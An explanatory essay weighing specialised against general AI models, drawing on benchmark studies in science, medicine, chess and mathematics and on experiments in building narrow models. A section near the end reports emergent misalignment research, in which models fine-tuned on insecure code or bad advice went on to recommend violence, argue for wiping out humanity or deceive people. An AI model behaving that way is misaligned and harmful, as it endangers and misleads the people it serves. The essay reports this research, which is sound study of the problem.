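Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts based the questions on published papers and laboratory work, and supplied evidence such as microscope images and spectra. They removed or revised questions that a model could answer from the text alone. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent, and the four science models 25.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9 per cent.

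This is weaker evidence against specialised models than the gap makes it look. All four science models belong to one family, Intern, because few science models can handle images. Another developer's models might have done better. Han and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, also tested several of Alibaba's own general models. They acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialising from those of model size, training and settings.

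The questions may favour breadth, as real laboratory work often does, because 514 of the 1,116 involved more than one of the three sciences. A model limited to chemistry would be poorly equipped to answer these. Models of both kinds scored lower on them, averaging 32.0 per cent against 38.6 per cent on the rest.

Intern-S1-Pro, one of the four losing specialists, served as the generalist in a comparison its developers reported. They tested it against a smaller model made for biology on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models had trained on the same underlying biological data, although the developers reworded it into more fluent text for Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 of the tasks and averaged 52.45 to the biology model's 39.24.

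The most lopsided result was on a task about protein fluorescence, where the broader model scored 78.14 and the specialist biology model scored 2.57. The specialist had apparently failed to learn that task at all, so the result is weak evidence about specialists in general. Without it, the broader model would still lead clearly, with an average of about 51.2 to 41.1. The specialist clearly won some other tasks, scoring 63.09 to 34.50 at assigning RNA molecules to families and 74.26 to 58.51 at predicting whether an RNA molecule and a protein interact.

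*Intern-S1-Pro* also gives scores for four leading general models of the time, apparently on the same tasks, since its own average is the same in both comparisons.

| Model | Average score on the biology tasks |
|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52.5 |
| Biology specialist | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 6.2 |

The biology specialist scored lower than a broad model that had trained on the specialist's data, but more than three times as high as any of the other general models. Size can't explain these results. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, like Intern-S1-Pro, but scored just over a quarter as high as the small specialist. For these tasks, training on the right data mattered more than size or breadth. Newer general models may do better, particularly if their developers add such data.

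The reason Intern-S1-Pro beat the specialist is less clear. Its makers credit both its size and its general reasoning, but they would have to compare it with an equally large biology-only model to separate the two effects.

### Medical models of the same size

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared a general model, Gemma, with its medical version, MedGemma. Both have 27 billion parameters, so neither had an advantage in size. The models wrote the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones. Three other AI models marked the conclusions out of 5, and their marks agreed fairly closely with those of human annotators with medical or biological training.

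| What the models received | Gemma | MedGemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title only | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Abstracts of the right studies | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Five search results per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten search results per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that the benefit of medical training largely disappears once a model has documents to work from. Their results with the right abstracts support this, but MedGemma kept most of its lead when the models worked from five search results per query. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the differences between the last three rows may be due to chance.

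Giving Gemma the right abstracts raised its score by 0.81, about twice as much as medical training did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger general model, scored 2.90 when given only the title, higher than the medically trained MedGemma scored with the abstracts.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages, and most medical models failed to beat their general counterparts. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, for instance, scored 20.2, compared with 29.0 for the general Llama model of the same size. MedGemma did beat Gemma, but only by 40.8 to 39.9, a difference that could easily be chance.

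Medical models also tended to improve a lot when the researchers put five worked examples before each question. One model's score rose from 14.2 to 33.1. Wu and colleagues suggest that these models had trained on too narrow a range of instructions. If so, their first scores understated their medical knowledge, because they needed help to interpret the questions.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, looked inside the same UltraMedical model and its general counterpart. They asked each model whether a term in a patient's notes was medical jargon. The general model was right 58.8 per cent of the time and the medical one 53.1 per cent. On 368 questions only the medical model was wrong, and in 367 of those it had called an ordinary term jargon.

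The medical model had kept its knowledge. The parts of the network most useful for recognising and defining jargon were largely the same in both models, but medical training had put too much weight on a few parts that favoured the answer "jargon". The model had learned that words in medical notes tend to be technical, so it gave that answer too often. When Keng and Sun adjusted the weights, the gap closed.

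These results don't prove that medical training is useless. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it warns against blaming fine-tuning, because the models also differed in age, design and scale. A medical model built on last year's general model can perform worse than this year's general model even if the medical training helped.

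### Two studies of clinical AI tools

Doctors already use specialised AI products. The two best known are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinical questions. Two studies in June 2026 compared such products with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

The first was *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the researchers tested the two products and three general models on 500 exam questions, 500 items from the HealthBench benchmark, and 100 real questions from doctors. On the exam questions, the general models scored between 90.2 and 97.4 per cent, compared with 89.6 for OpenEvidence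 and 88.4 for UpToDate. The gap was much wider on HealthBench, where GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. Twelve clinicians graded the answers to the doctors' questions without knowing which system had written them, and they also preferred the general models.

In the second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialities, again without being told which systems had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The same margin was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and −21.1 points for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness and the quality of its sources.

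There are reasons to doubt both studies. OpenEvidence says that Oermann's team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says that the authors disclosed their relevant interests (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Reviewers had also warned that general models may have trained on the answers to the two public benchmarks. In the other study, the researchers had no ties to OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the doctors, and most of the questions came from its users. Only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation.

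The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used HealthBench. OpenEvidence lost badly on it in the first study, but in the second it came out ahead on HealthBench questions, by 14.1 points for accuracy. The use of AI graders probably doesn't explain the difference. Oermann's team used AI models to grade the HealthBench answers, but when Feng and colleagues had AI models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors, the models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best. The two studies also tested different versions of some general models, and OpenEvidence may have changed between them.

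Neither study provides much evidence about specialisation itself, because the makers of the clinical tools don't publish which base models they use or how they train them. OpenEvidence could be a general model with good medical sources and a layout that suits doctors. If so, its lead in the second study would be evidence for adapting general models to a job rather than for building narrow ones. The studies also didn't measure whether patients did better.

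### Chess

Specialists have a much clearer lead in chess. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points predicts the leader's share of the points in a match:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On 19 April 2026, a leading ranking of chess engines rated Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. With a rating lead of 208, Stockfish should take about 77 per cent of the points in a match between them.

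General language models are far behind both. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that none could beat an engine set to play like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. General models also differ widely from one another. In *Game Arena* (2026), which had ten of them play each other, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rated 1,325 and Grok 4 rated 773 on the arena's own scale, which can't be compared with the engines' ratings. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which launched the arena, said that specialised engines would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".

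Training a language model on chess can make it much better at the game. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a model called Queen, which learned over seven rounds of training to reproduce the results of a search through future moves. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697. Queen and two leading general models, Gemini and OpenAI's Sol, each played 32 games against a set of engines. Queen's rating was more than 450 points above Gemini's and more than 600 above Sol's, so it would be expected to win about 95 per cent of the available points in games against Gemini and 97 per cent against Sol.

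Queen was still rated below Leela. Its makers attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words, which a chess engine doesn't have to do. In chess, as in biology, the general models without the right training came last. The general model with that training beat the specialist in biology but not in chess.

A model's size matters little in chess. DeepMind's grandmaster-level network has 270 million parameters, while Intern-S1-Pro, a general model, uses about 80 times as many for each piece of text it processes, a small fraction of its trillion parameters. Someone who only wants strong chess moves has no reason to pay for a large general model.

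### Proteins, hurricanes and mammograms

Goldfeder and colleagues rely most on the example of AlphaFold. They attribute its success in predicting protein structures to training and design choices aimed at that one task, and doubt that a system also built to fold laundry would predict them as well. The RNA experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, on a related problem, gives some support to this view, since only the specialised system could do the task alone.

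Weather agencies also use purpose-built AI. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a hurricane model whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry (2026) compared its forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center, by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead, and had predicted their strength about as well.

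*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

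These results show that narrow systems can do valuable work extremely well, but not that general models would do it worse, because the comparisons were with radiologists, official forecasters and older weather models. The mammography trial tested AI working with radiologists, so it isn't evidence that a narrow system can replace them.

General models are likely to struggle with signals such as heartbeats and earthquakes, because they learn mostly from text and ordinary pictures, while these signals reach a computer as long series of measurements. Writing out a million measurements as text is clumsy and can lose information. Intern-S1-Pro therefore has a separate module that shortens each signal before passing it to the language model. In its makers' report, it beat several general models on all nine tests of scientific signals, in one case by 88.3 to 17.9. Those general models were mostly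 small or old, so the gap may be narrower now.

A general model can also rely on specialised models to interpret signals. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two narrow models turn heart tracings and ultrasound scans into written findings, which a general language model then combines with the patient's history. In judging which patients were at high risk, the system scored 0.866 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best team built from general models scored 0.823, and the best medical language model scored 0.801. The system also scored highest on the other two tasks, finding the cause of the illness and judging its severity. The researchers were testing their own design, but the result fits the RNA experiment.

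### Mathematics

Specialised systems do not always win at difficult technical work. General models are very good at mathematics, even though its clear rules and computer-checkable formal proofs might seem to favour specialists. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports that GPT-5.2 answered every question from a 2025 American mathematics competition correctly, while the science model scored 93.1 per cent. On a harder set of 400 Olympiad-style problems, GPT-5.2 led by 86.3 to 77.3, although it scored 10.2 on the biology tasks.

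The results of late 2026 are far more impressive, but it is less clear what kind of model produced them. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of these problems, which professional mathematicians had left open.

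On the same day, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

OpenAI hasn't released the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can't test whether it is good at anything besides mathematics. It could be a general model, or one that OpenAI trained heavily for proofs. Even in the second case, it would be very different from a chess engine, because it has considerable breadth within mathematics. It took on 372 open problems from one prompt, and engineers did not build a separate system for each.

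Language models may do so well at mathematics because mathematicians write their work down in words and symbols. A model can learn habits of careful argument from those writings that also help it with programming or physics. In protein folding, the sequences are also strings of letters, but people don't write to each other in them, and a model learns very little about what the letters do from reading a billion web pages.

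### Which tasks favour a specialist?

The evidence most favours specialised systems when the task stays the same, somebody has plenty of the right data, and the data don't look like ordinary text. Predicting hurricane tracks and reading mammograms meet all these conditions. Chess differs slightly because positions can be written as text, but the best move depends on exact calculation that language models do badly. A general model's wide knowledge helps little with any of these tasks.

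General models have the advantage when requests are made in words and could be about almost anything. A medical question may turn on a drug interaction, a badly translated letter or a patient's fear of needles, and nobody can list all the possibilities beforehand. A model trained too narrowly can misinterpret the question, as UltraMedical did when it treated ordinary words as jargon. Giving a general model good documents will often be more worthwhile than retraining it.

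This division complicates the argument for narrow AI. Specialised systems do best on tasks that people have already isolated and defined precisely. Someone still has to decide that a patient needs a scan and explain the result to her, and general models are better suited to those tasks.

The boundary can also move without any new discovery. Intern-S1-Pro did well at biology because its makers added biological data to a broad model, and other developers could do the same for other fields. But a general model's lead may not matter if a small specialised model is good enough and much cheaper.

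Some doctors already divide their questions this way. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose. When he wants a second opinion on a difficult case, he rewrites the question for a general model.

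## Can a strong narrow system be built without a general one?

OpenEvidence, which doctors can use to look up doses, may run on a general model, but the company doesn't publish its base model. If it runs on one, it fails the construction reading of "without AGI", which forbids using a general model even to build the narrow ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that developers usually make a model for one field by fine-tuning a general model rather than training one from scratch. Developers may do this only for convenience, but some narrow skills may also be impractical to learn by training on those skills alone.

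### Learning a hard task through easier ones

Michaud and colleagues tested this with a puzzle. A neural network receives a row of ones and zeros, made up of control bits followed by task bits. The control bits determine which task bits the network has to check, and the network has to decide whether those contain an odd or an even number of ones.

Suppose there are two control bits and eight task bits. When only the first control bit is on, the network has to check the 1st, 4th and 6th task bits. When only the second is on, it has to check the 2nd, 3rd and 8th. When both are on, it has to check all six. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, the right answers are:

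| Control bits | Task bits to check | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1st, 4th, 6th | 3 | Odd |
| 0 1 | 2nd, 3rd, 8th | 2 | Even |
| 1 1 | All six | 5 | Odd |

The network has to learn from many rows and their right answers which task bits go with which control bit. A network that can already do the two simple tasks needs to learn very little more for the composite one, because an odd number plus an even number is always odd.

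The real experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each simple task involved four task bits, and the composite task involved all 16 bits used by the simple tasks. Of the 40 networks trained on the simple tasks as well as the composite one, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within 2 billion examples.

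There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, and a network can't find the right ones by gradual improvement. Even with 15 of the right digits, its answer is no better than chance, because the missing digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. Each simple task has only 635,376 possible sets of four digits, few enough for a network to find the right one. Once it has found all four sets, it only has to combine four answers.

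Networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) learned the composite task much faster than networks with one. This fits the idea that the first layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines the results. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task when they had the simple ones to practise on.

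Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such a strong effect. They point out that people in many fields already train specialised models only on data from their own field. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't have to learn from a huge collection of text first.

The puzzle is also weaker evidence for general training than a score of 27 to 0 suggests. All four extra tasks were parts of the composite one, so the successful networks were trained well in one subject rather than across many. Somebody who knew the parts of a real task could teach a narrow system only those parts. But people often don't know the parts. Someone who wants a program to summarise clinical notes, for example, would struggle to list everything it has to understand first. Training on a very wide range of text probably covers most of the list without anybody having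 to write it.

### Training on the text of one field

Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) tried something similar with real text in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They sorted a large collection of web pages into 16 subject areas and trained a separate language model for each. In some versions, all 16 models started as copies of one model that had been trained on every subject. In another, each model was trained only on its own subject from the beginning. At 1.3 billion parameters, the models trained only on their own subject did much worse than those that started from a shared general model.

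The main reason may be the limited amount of training available. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If developers divide 120 billion tokens of training among 16 models built from scratch, each model gets 7.5 billion. If they instead use 40 billion to train one general model, they can divide the remaining 80 billion among 16 copies of it, giving each copy 5 billion tokens on its own subject. Each of the 16 models has then trained on 45 billion tokens, and the total is still 120 billion.

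The result shows that a general phase reduces the training needed to build 16 models, but not that a single narrow model needs one. A developer who wanted only a legal model could spend all 120 billion tokens on law, if that much legal text existed. Seto and colleagues found that much smaller models, with 125 million parameters, did better with no general phase. They explain that even the shortest general phase they tried gave models of this size more than enough training.

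The experiment also supports specialising later. With a larger training budget, Seto and colleagues used slightly less than half of it for the general phase and the rest for the 16 subjects. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. On specialised text such as court opinions and scientific papers, the specialised models' perplexity was on average about 9 per cent lower than that of a single model of the same size trained on everything throughout.

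Software engineering provides a more direct comparison. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, collected 18.5 billion tokens of what programmers write around their code, such as bug reports and Stack Overflow questions, and removed the code itself. They trained existing language models on this text, along with new models that had the same designs but random starting values. The new models were usually clearly worse, both at software engineering tasks and at understanding ordinary English. They were competitive only when they were small and had plenty of text.

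Peña and Herbold gave both models in each pair the same amount of new training, but the existing models had also had all their earlier training. This is a fair comparison for a company that can download a general model for free, but a less fair test of what domain-only training could achieve with equal resources. Peña and Herbold cite PubMedBERT, a biomedical model that was trained from scratch on abundant text from its field and did better than an adapted general model.

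Their results also only slightly support adapting general models. Extra training on software text produced small gains, most of them statistically inconclusive, and they were especially small for the newest models. Good general training may already be enough for this kind of work.

Many fields have far less text than biomedicine. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) suggests mixing a small field's data into general training from the start and repeating it 10 to 50 times, instead of saving it for fine-tuning. It tested this on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs. On subjects far from ordinary web text, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way did better than one with 3 billion that had standard general training. Introducing specialised data early can therefore let a developer use a smaller model, but the method still relies on general training.

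### A language model that knows only beams

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model trained only on how cylindrical shafts bend and break under load. The model has 37.5 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 60,000 engineering problems with worked solutions, written in Portuguese. The word "monotropic" comes from a theory of autism, where it describes attention concentrated on a few interests instead of spread over many.

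On 6,000 new problems of the same kind, Mini-Enedina had a perplexity of about 1.08, where 1 would mean complete certainty about every token. All its answers passed automatic checks of their structure and numbers, but on the longest problems it stopped in the right place only 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked it about history or literature, it produced repetitive nonsense. They had hoped for an explicit refusal, but they argue that nonsense is safer than a confident wrong answer because any user can see that something is wrong.

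The perplexity makes the model look better than it is, as Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge, because much of each solution is standard computer code and formatting that is easy to predict. No engineer assessed the answers, and the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so nobody knows how the model would handle a question in a working engineer's own words.

The experiment also did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model of similar size fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems, so it can't show that training only on beams is better than starting from a general model. It does show that training on a single domain can work for a language task if the task is narrow enough and its language regular enough.

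Mini-Enedina could do without general text because its makers could generate an unlimited supply of correct examples with software that already solved the equations of beam theory. This also limits what the model adds, since an engineer could run that software directly. The method is hardest to apply in fields where no program can yet produce the right answers, which is where a new narrow system would be most useful.

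### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Developers who can't train a strong narrow model from scratch can try to make one from a general model. In *distillation*, they train a small new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. For each piece of text, the student learns the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that came next. In *pruning*, developers delete parts of the large network that the task doesn't need, then train the remaining network further to recover lost performance.

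Michaud and colleagues prune a network by estimating how much switching off each neuron would change the network's error on the wanted task, then deleting the neurons that matter least. This is difficult because a network usually spreads each skill across many neurons that other skills also use.

Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent three subjects. It could use neuron 1 for Python, neuron 2 for French, and both at half strength for cookery. An engineer who deletes neuron 2 to remove French also damages cookery. Large networks probably have the same problem on a much bigger scale, because they have to represent more things than they have neurons. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate.

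Michaud and colleagues trained their puzzle networks on two separate families of tasks, then tried to keep one family's composite task and remove the other's. Even after they pruned a network as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted one. How often this happened depended on the networks' random starting values.

They had more success when they prepared the network before pruning it. They trained it further on the wanted task alone, while minimising

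error on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons' connections)

where λ (lambda) sets how much the second part counts. A neuron that doesn't reduce the error enough to justify its connections shrinks towards zero. After this treatment they could prune the network harder, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

The researchers then tried to make a specialist in the programming language Python from Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters. For a given final size and amount of Python data, pruning and retraining the model worked much better than training a new one from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama. In one version, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After about 5,400 steps of further training, this version matched the original model's cross-entropy loss on Python, about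 1.3 nats.

Deleting parts at random worked almost as well. At the point where the carefully pruned model matched the original, the randomly pruned one scored 1.301 nats. If Llama had stored its Python knowledge in a distinct set of neurons that the method could find, random deletion should have done lasting damage.

The pruned models may not have been narrow. Michaud and colleagues tested them only on Python, so the models may have kept abilities in unrelated subjects such as Roman history. The comparison with training from scratch also leaves out the cost of training Llama. Pruning is therefore a promising way to get a small specialist model from an existing general one, but it can't satisfy the construction reading because it needs the general model first.

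Whether pruning could produce a narrow system as strong as a general one depends on what makes general models capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model may have learned a huge number of separate skills, in which case engineers should eventually be able to copy the ones they want into a smaller network. Or its abilities may come mostly from a single method of reasoning applied to everything. A narrow system would then need that same method to be equally strong, and making the model narrower without weakening it could be very difficult.

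### Broad knowledge, one job

A system with broad knowledge might still be narrow if its task is narrow. Drexler argues that a system can have such knowledge and still do only one bounded task, such as translation. Translating novels, contracts and chemistry textbooks well requires some knowledge of human motives, law and chemistry. But the system only receives text in one language and returns it in another, and then the task ends. Training that rewards only quick, accurate translation does not reinforce using that knowledge for anything else.

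Google's 2016 translation system, an early case, learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs on all sorts of subjects. A later version handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a model for one pair, and did nearly as well as the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations inside the network, whatever language they were in. Although the system only translated, it had apparently learned something about meaning that was not specific to any one language.

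Translation also weakens Aguirre's condition that a task be well-defined. Nobody has written a formal definition of what it means to translate a sentence. Training examples and a score served instead, and the resulting system had a clear limit on what it does. A task can therefore suit a narrow system even if people can't describe it precisely, as long as they can supply enough good examples.

Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like translation. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in a system that drives a car or helps plan a city's transport, but he thinks it could create enormous risks in an autonomous company whose only aim is profit. Unlike translating a text, pursuing profit is a task with no end point.

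### When narrow training has broad effects

Google trained its system as a translator from the beginning. Developers now often start with a general model that can already hold a conversation, write code and give advice, and fine-tune it for one job. Drexler's argument applies less well to these models because, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025, training on a narrow task can also cause harmful behavior outside that task.

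Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included suggestions to use violence to make money quickly and arguments for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

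The best-known figure for this effect overstates how often it occurs. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because the results were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment and found the effect again in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large, with more than 200 billion parameters.

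Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can disturb a model a little. In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. The secure-code model's completion described ending the friendship, while the insecure-code model's described hunting the person down with a gun.

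Models usually learned to write insecure code well before their other behaviour changed. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. In the other two, stopping in time would have kept only 75 or 87 per cent. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long and that developers can generally prevent it.

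Domingues and colleagues tested a wider range of training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as incorrect financial advice, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions from other fields. Their score for each behaviour is

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives people in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, it scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always behaves badly. The models' average scores across all the behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

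Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been incompetent rather than misaligned. Qwen's near-perfect score may reflect its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method changed a smaller part of it than of the other models. The six models in between scored from 0.079 to 0.306.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its score. This may not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues studied had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects. The insecure code also produced almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions in these smaller models. Other datasets had much stronger effects, and the more detailed tests revealed changes that did not show up in answers to the eight questions.

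The effect can also depend on trivial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but this turned out to be mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread in this way. Some think that a general model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious one. Others attribute the effect to the intentions that the examples imply, or to the training process itself. A model trained without any text about malicious people would presumably have no such character to strengthen. Mini-Enedina can't recommend violence because it can only generate text about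 shafts.

These findings show that fine-tuning a general model for one job doesn't turn it into a system that can do only that job. Its other abilities remain, and the training can alter them in ways that tests of that job would miss. The findings don't show that every narrow fine-tune is dangerous. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and those models hardly changed.

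This leaves Drexler's argument intact for systems like Google's translator, but weakens it for a translator made from a chatbot. The developer could make the program return only translations, which would hide most of the change from users. It is harder to say whether this would keep the translations faithful, and none of these studies tested it.

### Doing without a general model

A strong narrow system can clearly be built without a general one for tasks such as chess and predicting protein structures, where specialists have plenty of data in their own field. This is much harder for work that depends on language. Nobody has proved that a strong legal or medical model must start from a general one, and the results for small models and for PubMedBERT suggest that this is not always necessary. But every system built separately has to learn language first. If that takes 40 billion tokens, the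 length of Apple's short general phase, then a thousand separate systems need 40 trillion tokens in total, while a thousand systems that share a general phase need 40 billion, plus whatever each speciality requires.

The general model in this arrangement can be quite weak. The models in Apple's main comparison had 1.3 billion parameters and were far from being AGIs. The single-system reading can therefore survive even if the construction reading is abandoned.

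In the imaginary hospital, the record-keeper would be the hardest of the four programs to build without a general model. A small model trained only on hospital records might learn to file standard forms. But it would need training on text about much more than hospitals to understand a tired doctor's notes that mention a patient's divorce and dog along with their chest pain.

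## Who would handle tasks that no system was built for?

Suppose a flood cuts the road to the imaginary hospital, and 30 patients have to spend the night in a school gym. Somebody has to decide who is fit to travel, find enough oxygen, and keep records without a network. None of the hospital's four programs does any of this. Nobody would have ordered a program for it beforehand, and a supplier would need more time to build one than the emergency would last.

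The flood illustrates the most serious objection to covering human needs gradually with narrow AI. Needs change, and although each kind of unusual case is rare, there are so many kinds that a large organisation meets one nearly every day.

### A job with 20 tasks

A small gap in the coverage of tasks can leave a large gap in the coverage of jobs. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, and for each there is a 95 per cent chance that some machine can do it acceptably. If the chances are independent, the probability that machines can do the whole job is

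0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

In an economy with 1,000 such jobs, machines could do 95 per cent of the tasks but take over only about 360 of the jobs. Each of the others would still need a person for at least one task. To take over 95 per cent of the jobs, machines would have to do about 99.7 per cent of the tasks.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Of the 20,000 tasks in the 1,000 jobs, 1,000 have no machine. If those tasks all belong to the same 50 jobs, machines can take over the other 950 completely, but if every job contains exactly one, machines can't completely take over any. Real gaps could be concentrated in a few jobs or spread across many. Machines without nimble hands would fail mostly at manual jobs, while machines that can't calm an angry customer would leave one gap in each of many jobs.

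People could do the tasks that no system covers. The average job has one such task, so if all tasks take equally long, 50 people could in principle do the leftover work of all 1,000 jobs. That might satisfy someone who only wanted machines to do most of the work. But the leftover tasks come from all over the economy, so to make up for the machines' lack of generality, employers would have to hire people who are unusually versatile or quick to learn.

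The machines also have to recognise the tasks they can't do. The table assumes that a person succeeds at every task the machines hand over, and that the machines fail at the uncovered tasks they keep.

| Uncovered tasks handed to a person | Tasks done acceptably | Jobs with all 20 tasks done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

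So a modest improvement in recognising unfamiliar cases can help as much as adding many new machines. Recognising them is hard for a narrow system, because a program trained only on scans has little basis for judging what a scan can't reveal. Broader systems can fail at it too. Some language models kept consulting a weak astronomy specialist when they could have answered correctly themselves.

### The cost of rare cases

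Building more systems closes the gap more and more slowly if rare cases are numerous enough. People might, for example, make a million types of request, with the second most common type coming up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. (The frequencies of English words roughly follow this pattern.) One system for each of the 1,000 most common types would then handle 52 per cent of requests. It would take 10,000 systems to handle 68 per cent and 100,000 to handle 84 per cent. Each tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points, so handling the remaining 16 per cent would take another 900,000 systems.

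Nobody has shown that human needs follow this pattern, and a different one would change the numbers. But if there is a long tail of rare requests, early successes are a poor guide to how hard it would be to cover the rest. Von Wendt uses cars, aircraft and dishwashers to show what single-purpose inventions can do, but these all meet needs that millions of people have every week, and no manufacturer will design a machine for a need that one person has once.

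People cope with rare cases by combining things they already know, rather than learning each case separately. A nurse who has never evacuated a ward can draw on what they know about oxygen, frightened patients and packing a van.

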